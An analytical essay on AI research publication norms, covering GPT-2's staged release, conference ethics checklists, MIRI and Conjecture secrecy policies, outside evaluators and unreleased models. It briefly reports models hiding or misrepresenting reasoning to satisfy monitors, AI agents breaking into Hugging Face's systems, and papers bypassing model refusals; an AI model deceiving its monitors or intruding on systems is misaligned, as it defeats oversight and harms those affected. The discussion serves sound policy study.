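By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Several developers imitated OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face withheld some of its own language models, and the makers of Grover, the fake-news program mentioned earlier, withheld its larger versions at first. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to show how feasible replication was. Leahy's decision therefore did little to limit access to such a model, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect.

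The GPT-2 episode showed that a laboratory can delay a release for months and persuade some of its rivals to do the same, without any law or agreement. It did not show whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of visible misuse could mean either that OpenAI's caution gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need it. The episode also offers little evidence about a model that could do serious damage within a week of its release, because by the time anyone noticed a problem at one stage of the release, it would be too late to stop it at the next.

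### The rules that followed

Crootof complained in 2019 that AI researchers had no agreed obligations about publication. The Partnership on AI had already begun discussing the subject with OpenAI and others, and two years later it proposed some. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

1. Researchers should say in their papers what is new, why they did the work, what harm it might lead to and how much computing power it took.
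2. They should make it normal to discuss such harm with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible harm early, while the plans can still change.
4. They should praise people who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should ask referees whether authors have considered the consequences properly.
6. They should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

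The last two recommendations divide the work sensibly. An ordinary referee can tell whether authors have thought seriously about misuse, much as she can tell whether they have read the earlier literature. Deciding whether to suppress a paper requires different knowledge and gives one person a great deal of power. If referees did both, authors would also have a reason to say as little as possible about the dangers.

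Partnership on AI wants authors to discuss possible harms in proportion to how much their work adds. A paper that slightly improves face recognition could just cite someone else's discussion of surveillance. But a small improvement can still make a harmful technology practical for the first time, and the separate review is meant to catch such cases. Reporting the computing power used helps others estimate which attackers could afford to repeat the work, although attackers can read the figure too.

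These recommendations are not binding, but conferences can impose requirements because researchers need to publish at them to advance their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring papers to include a statement of the work's broader impact, which did not count towards the page limit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) welcomed the requirement but warned that the statement could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Researchers who first consider misuse just before the deadline can't easily change a finished project.

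A year later NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. NeurIPS (2021) developed it with dozens of researchers and took some of the wording from earlier checklists on reproducibility and responsible AI. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions about reproducibility, openness, ethics and effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete than an essay and easier to compare between papers, but it is also easier to answer without thinking.

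NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026. It rejects papers without one before review, and authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Suitable safeguards include conditions of use, restricted access and filters that block harmful output. The question does not cover dangerous methods explained in the paper's text.

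NeurIPS does not generally reject a paper because its authors answer "no" to a checklist question, provided they explain why. It is stricter about reproducibility. Authors need not release their code, but they must give other researchers some reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as detailed instructions or access to a running model. A team with a dangerous model can therefore keep the weights private and let registered users test its claims.

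Researchers who work on language submit many of their papers through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system with its own checklist. The checklist suggests that authors restrict access to risky models, publish defences along with attacks and consider ways to monitor misuse. Since 2025 the completed checklists have appeared as appendices to accepted papers, beginning with EMNLP, a large conference, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). NeurIPS publishes its checklists too. Publishing the checklists gives authors some reason to answer carefully, because readers can compare what the authors promised with what they released.

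### Whether authors act on the risks they name

Some of the best evidence on what authors do comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems without step-by-step human direction. Companies pay for such attacks to find their own weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same program against someone else's network.

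Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) acknowledged that the work could serve harmful ends. Only eight (15 percent) included a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the program or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems secure, raises the share to 33 percent. Forty-nine papers described precautions that protected their own experiments, such as running them on an isolated network.

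Of the 54 papers, 21 came with public code, and six more printed the prompts that direct the attack. Only four teams said they were withholding their code or restricting access for security reasons. The other 23 papers did not mention whether the program was available. The study counts withholding as a countermeasure, and it was the only concrete one in those four papers. Only four other papers included a concrete countermeasure.

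Nine papers described getting around an AI model's built-in refusals, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. The one team that found new flaws in ordinary software did report them. According to Happe and Cito, the habit of bypassing refusals without reporting it began with two early papers, one of which was their own.

These figures do not show that half the teams behaved irresponsibly. Most of the programs automate attacks that experts already know, and defenders can use published code to test their own networks. But ready-made software enables attacks by people who could not have written it, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework predicts. The study also records only what authors wrote, so it would miss a team that warned a company privately or withheld its code for safety without saying so.

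The study also does not test the newest rules. Six leading security conferences, including USENIX, now have ethics requirements and reserve the right to reject papers that ignore them. Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 versions of these rules, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for later work. Peer review had made no obvious difference by then, as preprints in the sample discussed ethics more often than peer-reviewed papers did. With so few papers, this may be chance.

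Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because most of them require authors to describe harm and few require authors to prevent it. Their data partly support this. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged harmful uses, 16 gave defenders general advice or did something more concrete, compared with two of the other 23. Seven of the 31 included concrete countermeasures, compared with one of the 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring every author to mention misuse might therefore produce much more general advice and little else. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors what they did to prevent harm and what harm they decided to accept. Authors could still answer these questions poorly, but it would be harder to answer them without saying anything substantive.

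#### A paper that did more

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, took many of the steps that most of those 54 papers lack. A computer worm is a harmful program that copies itself from one machine to another. Before posting the paper, the researchers consulted several offices at their university about how to release it and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced what they published, and they removed some details from the public version.

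The team also plans to let vetted researchers apply for a copy of the worm, on agreed terms and for defensive work only. When the preprint appeared, the university was still setting up this process and the paper was under peer review. Until the process opens, most outside researchers have to judge the findings from an edited description. The team intends to release its test environment to everyone, which would let other people try out defences without having the worm.

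A software company told about a flaw can repair its product by a deadline, whereas officials given advance notice of a paper can mostly only warn people and prepare. The notice was still worthwhile, because it took the researchers little effort and gave people outside the team a chance to object before publication. The university's review is a weaker check than it may appear, since universities like their researchers to publish striking results. One careful paper also doesn't show how common such care is.

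### Restricted models and published findings in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI decided for itself when to release GPT-2, but by 2026 the American government was making some of these decisions. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reported in June that the White House had told OpenAI not to release its new model GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government feared cyberattacks, and had blocked Anthropic's model Fable earlier that month for the same reason.

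Hashim considers this in effect a licensing system. He is glad that the government acted, but notes that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Without one, a company can't know in advance what it has to prove, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Altman said he had told the government that he did not want this arrangement in the long term. The delay was reportedly meant partly to give officials time to finish a proper system of tests.

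These restrictions on products determined who could use a model, and the people who complained about them were often customers. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over its bans on Fable and Mythos, which it said threatened its existence. Whether to publish a finding is a separate decision. Anthropic reported in April what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software, although only about 50 organisations had access to the model. OpenAI later published 722 mathematical manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them. A company can also sell a model to millions of people without publishing anything about how it works.

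Restricting a product and restricting research were easy to confuse with GPT-2, because the model was a research result that nobody was selling. Withholding its weights kept it from spammers, but also from scientists who wanted to check OpenAI's claims. Today a government that fears cyberattacks can restrict a product and still let the company publish its findings about the danger. Restrictions on a product are also easier to reverse or tighten than a decision to publish. The National Security Agency reportedly lost its access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the White House, but that could not undo what its analysts had learned from the April report.

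Restricting a product makes findings about it harder to check. A scientist who doubts a published claim about GPT-5.6 needs to use the model to test it, and during the preview she would have needed approval from both the government and OpenAI. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters, since peer review takes longer. If the restriction lasted for years, readers would have to take the developer's word for its results unless the approved customers included independent researchers who were free to publish what they found.

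## AI research kept inside organisations

An AI company can withhold its research findings as well as its models, and it seldom has to explain why. A faster way to train models might help a reckless group build something dangerous, but it would also help a competitor win customers. If the company withholds the method without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it was worried about safety or competition. Two organisations that published their reasons are the easiest to judge.

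### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed Merton's norm, under which scientists publish their results unless they have a reason to keep them secret.

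MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", which means making vague questions about minds and goals precise enough to study. Its earlier work included logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Soares thought it very hard to predict whether such ideas would also help people build more powerful AI.

Soares preferred to wait before publishing MIRI's ideas, perhaps for a very long time, because it could take years to find out whether they were more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like this, Soares wrote, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise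 a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that do. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI in general before anyone knew how to make it safe. He acknowledged that this danger would matter less if powerful AI was already close, because other people would have little time to build on the ideas.

He also thought that openness was making his colleagues think less freely, because they tended to avoid ideas when they had not yet considered what someone might do with them. They reported that their discussions ranged further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with one another and judge its dangers before releasing it. The evidence for this benefit was thin, since it came from the researchers' own impressions, not a comparison of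 their output.

Several of MIRI's other reasons for secrecy were unrelated to danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that many people would benefit from them. He compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the physics into a few equations. MIRI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, but it too had mixed motives for secrecy, because keeping work private also saved effort.

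MIRI expected that keeping its research private would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. The difficulty with donors showed in a later online discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, where a reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations and hoped for concrete answers. The loss of criticism was probably more serious. Soares noted that outsiders often misunderstood MIRI's papers, and took this as a sign that outsiders would lose little if the papers stopped. But frequent misunderstanding can also mean that the ideas are not yet clear, and colleagues who share the same assumptions are the least likely to notice.

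MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the research had made less concrete progress than the institute expected and that it was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the unpublished research he had found most exciting had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. That research sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods that most of the field uses. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion during the 2025 fundraiser, still thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

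Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because ambitious research often fails when done openly too, and Soares was unsure of the cause. His admission is fairly credible, since an institute that depends on donations had little to gain from making it. But outsiders learned little about what MIRI had tried, so another group could spend years repeating the same failed work. MIRI had also argued for secrecy on the assumption that the research might succeed. Once its leaders lost hope, they had less reason to keep the ideas secret, although an idea that fails to make AI safe might still help someone make it more powerful.

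### Conjecture's three levels

MIRI had explained why it kept secrets but said less about how to run an organisation that has them. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published detailed rules for handling secrets in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had decided as a student not to release his copy of GPT-2. The rules covered only information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expressly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company.

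Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list could know about a secret project, and the list could include outsiders. Private information could go to named groups, such as everyone at the company or at another safety organisation. Anyone could know about public projects. Leahy, as the "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything, so that one person knew what the company was working on and could settle doubts.

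Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. If only five people are on a project, 95 percent each gives 77 percent overall, so cutting the list from 30 people to five helps about as much as raising each person's chance to 99 percent.

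Conjecture's rules made it much easier to keep a project secret than to release it. Any employee could ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. A secret project could become private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. It could then be published only if every member agreed again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the rules, and the candidates included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher.

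Like any veto, this rule will suppress some harmless work. If each of six members wrongly objects 5 percent of the time, they will block a harmless result more than a quarter of the time, before any outsider has voted. Conjecture accepted this because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. The outside vote was a good safeguard against commercial motives, since the advisers would not profit from the company's secrets, but a weaker one against excessive caution, because most of the candidates already worried about the same danger.

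The rules told staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible. This reduces leaks, but nobody can later check work that was never written down, and such work could fail the OECD's test of what counts as research. Employees who did not need to know were not supposed to learn even how many secret projects existed. If someone asked directly, however, staff were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

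Conjecture's policy shows why it is hard to infer a company's motive for secrecy from what it keeps secret. The policy's first example of dangerous information was code that trains AI models faster, which any AI company would want to keep from competitors. Conjecture also told staff not to reveal that it was using a published technique, because this would draw attention to the technique. That instruction makes sense both as a way to avoid an attention hazard and as a way to protect the business.

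### Companies that publish less

Google DeepMind's publication rules are harder to explain by danger alone. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had made it more difficult for its researchers to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, summarises the changes. Researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

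One former employee, who is not a neutral witness, complained that DeepMind now cared more about products than about releasing results for the public good. But the reported rule itself depends on whether a paper is strategic, not on whether it is dangerous. A six-month wait gives Google time to use an idea before its rivals do, but it would protect the public only if someone used that time to prepare a defence.

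John Ioannidis, who had earlier accused Theranos of "stealth research", and two colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies publish. They examined 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025, and posted their results as a preprint in July 2026. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies, or 52.4 percent, had never led a research paper. In 2025 the 317 start-ups led about 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, roughly one in a thousand.

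Sixteen of the companies produced 59.9 percent of the papers and received 92 percent of the citations, with OpenAI alone receiving 39.4 percent of citations. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees were researchers who had led five or more papers. The team found no relationship between a company's valuation and the number of papers it had led (correlation 0.017), so investors seemed neither to reward nor to punish companies for publishing.

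These figures depend heavily on what counts as a paper. Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, explains that the team counted 1,389 peer-reviewed works and 688 preprints whose first or last author worked at the company, since those positions usually indicate a major contribution. An engineer listed fourth on twenty papers would not appear among OpenAI's eight. The team also excluded blog posts and technical reports on company websites, although many AI companies now announce their work that way, sometimes with code or data that others can check.

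Counting only refereed work as research would leave out many of OpenAI's publications. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of how the company writes about ethics, reviewed 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote and found 43 of them, almost a quarter, on the company's own site. These include "system cards", the reports in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. No outside referee approved them, but other researchers can read and criticise them.

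A company that has led no papers may have no research to hide, since many start-ups build a product on someone else's model. Ioannidis and his colleagues could not count research that circulated only inside a company, so their preprint measures what companies publish but not what they withhold. They accept that protecting proprietary technology is a legitimate business choice and that people can reasonably disagree about whether companies have a duty to publish.

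People in the industry gave Grasso mostly commercial reasons for not publishing. A drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but an AI company gains little by revealing a technical advance. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It patented part of the idea, but the rest of the industry has used it for free. Peer review can also take months, by which time a start-up may have replaced its model. Chinese companies published more consistently than American ones in the study, which suggests that business strategy matters at least as much as danger, since a method is equally dangerous whichever country's companies publish it.

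### Safety research that stays internal

A company has a weaker commercial excuse for withholding research that makes AI safer than for withholding other research, at least if it says it fears accidents with other companies' models as well as its own. Suppose a technique prevents half of a certain kind of accident, accidents are spread evenly among users, and the company that found the technique serves a fifth of all users. If only that company uses the technique, it prevents 10 percent of the accidents, but if every company uses it, it prevents 50 percent. If the company kept the technique secret, other companies would also have to repeat the research, and university researchers would have to guess which problems companies had already solved.

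*On closed-door AI safety research* calls withholding safety research for commercial gain "safety hoarding". It suggests that a company might do this to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before its rivals when a strict law arrives. A company might also withhold a safety technique that costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company had not adopted it.

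The post also gives more mundane explanations, which its author thinks probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have. Some useful safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody at a conference would find interesting. The author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why.

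Current and former OpenAI employees have given different accounts of how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote in 2025 that most of it went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both could be right, since French-Owen was describing mainly practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, while Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work describing a problem at OpenAI without also publishing a solution.

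Two Anthropic researchers told the post's author that their company was generally willing to publish safety work, even when this hurt it commercially, but that teams weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it. This account deserves some caution because it comes from the company's own staff, though outsiders could test it by looking for published results that helped competitors.

#### When safety research is risky to publish

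Some safety research would help people do harm. A paper on how to get past a popular model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but other people can use it to misuse the model. Coordinated disclosure can handle many of these cases if the developer can fix the problem. Other safety research also improves performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the money paid for more powerful models. MIRI had worried about this kind of result, and people still disagree about whether publishing the technique did more good than harm.

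A published AI paper can also end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, a problem that virologists don't have. Suppose a team tests a model's honesty by leaving a fake password in a file and watching whether the model uses it. If the team publishes the exact files, later models may learn to recognise the test, and a good score will no longer show that they are honest. The researcher Alex Turner has raised the related worry that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to deceive people itself. He calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

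Both problems justify less secrecy than they may seem to. The honesty team could publish its method and scores, withholding only the files. Developers can also filter such papers out of their training data, although a company that wants a flattering score has little reason to.

Companies could share safety research with one another without making it public. The forum post describes the Frontier Model Forum as the most promising way to do this. Through this industry body, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The published description of the agreement does not seem to commit them to sharing techniques for dealing with those threats, which would be the most damaging thing to withhold. The post also suggests audits by outsiders who could read all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. An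 auditor could then say whether the company was withholding anything important, without revealing what it was.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Such an auditor is useful only if the company can't change its findings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, however, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

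The dispute was mainly about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and see much more than a customer would. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, an evaluator might report that a model learned to cheat because of a particular training step, which the company might want to keep secret because it is their best idea.

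Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

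Anthropic's rule for new firms is the more worrying of the two, because the public knows least about an evaluator on its first assignment. In the earlier example, a pass from an inspector who passed every safe solvent and one in ten unsafe ones raised the probability that a solvent was safe from 50 to 91 percent. If the manufacturer could edit her reports and turned half of the failures into passes, an unsafe solvent would pass 55 percent of the time, and a pass would raise the probability to only about 65 percent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.275)). Readers who didn't know about the editing would still put it at 91 percent. OpenAI's rule at least lets an evaluator warn readers that something is missing.

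The companies also have influence over their evaluators that is not written into any contract. They choose the evaluators and decide how much those evaluators see, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed at the White House in September includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work.

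A company can influence what outside investigators publish without anyone falsifying a report, as one completed investigation shows. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The investigators had planned two days at the company but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

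METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they had eventually received. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This admission makes the report more trustworthy, because readers know to allow for some tact. It also shows that a right to publish freely is worth less when the evaluator depends on the company for future access.

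An employee who shares a document with outsiders has even less protection than an evaluator. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, over an alleged leak. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that a memo he wrote criticising the company's security had counted against him. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. People who have seen neither document can't tell whether he revealed secret information or only opinions that were awkward for the company.

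### Models that nobody outside can test

By late 2026 the argument over publication had widened from findings to whole models. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep some models internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. But its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for programming and generating data.

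In April, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had dismissed this as "fear-based marketing". Altman had a competitor's reason to say so, and OpenAI was itself finishing a similar model that it planned to give only to a small group of companies. Mythos Preview did find thousands of flaws in other people's software, but the restriction could also have been good publicity, since even a true warning can impress investors.

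In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Her sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit before safety.

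The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't repeat the tests they described. Still, employees who own shares in an AI company generally lose money if it can't sell its best model, so their warnings are more credible than similar warnings from a rival. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, because the company's own use of the model can go wrong.

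Some people hope AI companies will keep their most powerful models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. This would keep the models from criminals, but it would also give the companies sole control of a valuable tool. The arrangement would therefore suit a cautious company and a greedy one equally well. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Checking a proof doesn't show other mathematicians whether the model that wrote it is safe.

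A company can restrict a model and still publish what it found, as with Mythos Preview. It could report, for example, how often an unreleased model concealed its reasoning. It might need to withhold the details of the monitoring so that later models don't learn to evade it, but the rate itself would not help anyone carry out an attack. Politicians have started asking for this kind of information. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

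### How to tell the motives apart

Most organisations that withhold research have more than one reason, so asking which is the "real" one is often pointless. It is more useful to look for behaviour that would make sense if the reason were danger, but would reduce profit or be unnecessary if the reason were commercial. The rules described above differ a good deal in how well they fit this description.

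| | What it restricts | When the restriction ends | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Most results | When release would have a specific benefit | None required |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Information that could speed up AGI | When the project's members and outside advisers agree | A panel of trusted researchers |
| DeepMind, 2025 | "Strategic" papers on generative AI | After six months | None reported |
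| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | A model that can attack software | When safeguards are ready | About 50 organisations with access |

A written criterion for withholding research helps if it can sometimes require the organisation to publish something it would prefer to hide. Conjecture's rule did not accept embarrassment alone as a reason for secrecy, so an employee could have cited it if Leahy had tried to suppress an awkward result. Navaie's signed form, which requires an explanation of who could misuse a result and how, would serve the same purpose. If "strategic" reasons are enough, the organisation can withhold almost anything.

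An end date for withholding research is informative only if it fits the danger. Ninety days makes sense for most software flaws. Six months makes sense for protecting a commercial advantage, but it makes sense for a danger only if someone can explain what will have changed by then. A condition such as "when safeguards are ready" fits the danger better than a date, but the company usually decides when the condition is met, so it should say in advance what evidence it would accept.

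A company that discovers how to stop its models deceiving people, and tells its competitors, has shown that it cares about more than its own sales. This is the hardest sign of such concern to fake, because the company gives away an advantage that a profit-seeking company would try to keep. Telling a regulator gives up less and so is weaker evidence, though a company that is hiding bad results will still be reluctant to do it. Neither kind of sharing makes the research much more reliable. In an earlier study of health-care start-ups, quoted by Healthcare Dive, the researchers wrote that confidential sharing with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". They were right about products that patients rely on, but someone who reads the research in confidence can still find out whether a claimed danger exists.

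An outside reviewer with access to everything could also look for a pattern in what a company withholds. Suppose the company has done 100 safety studies, 30 of which make its models look bad, and has withheld 20 studies, citing possible misuse. If embarrassment played no part, about six of those 20 should be unflattering. If 15 are, the reviewer has good reason to be suspicious. This wouldn't prove bad faith, because a study that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards is both dangerous and embarrassing. The reviewer would still have to read the 15 studies and judge whether publishing each one could help someone do harm.
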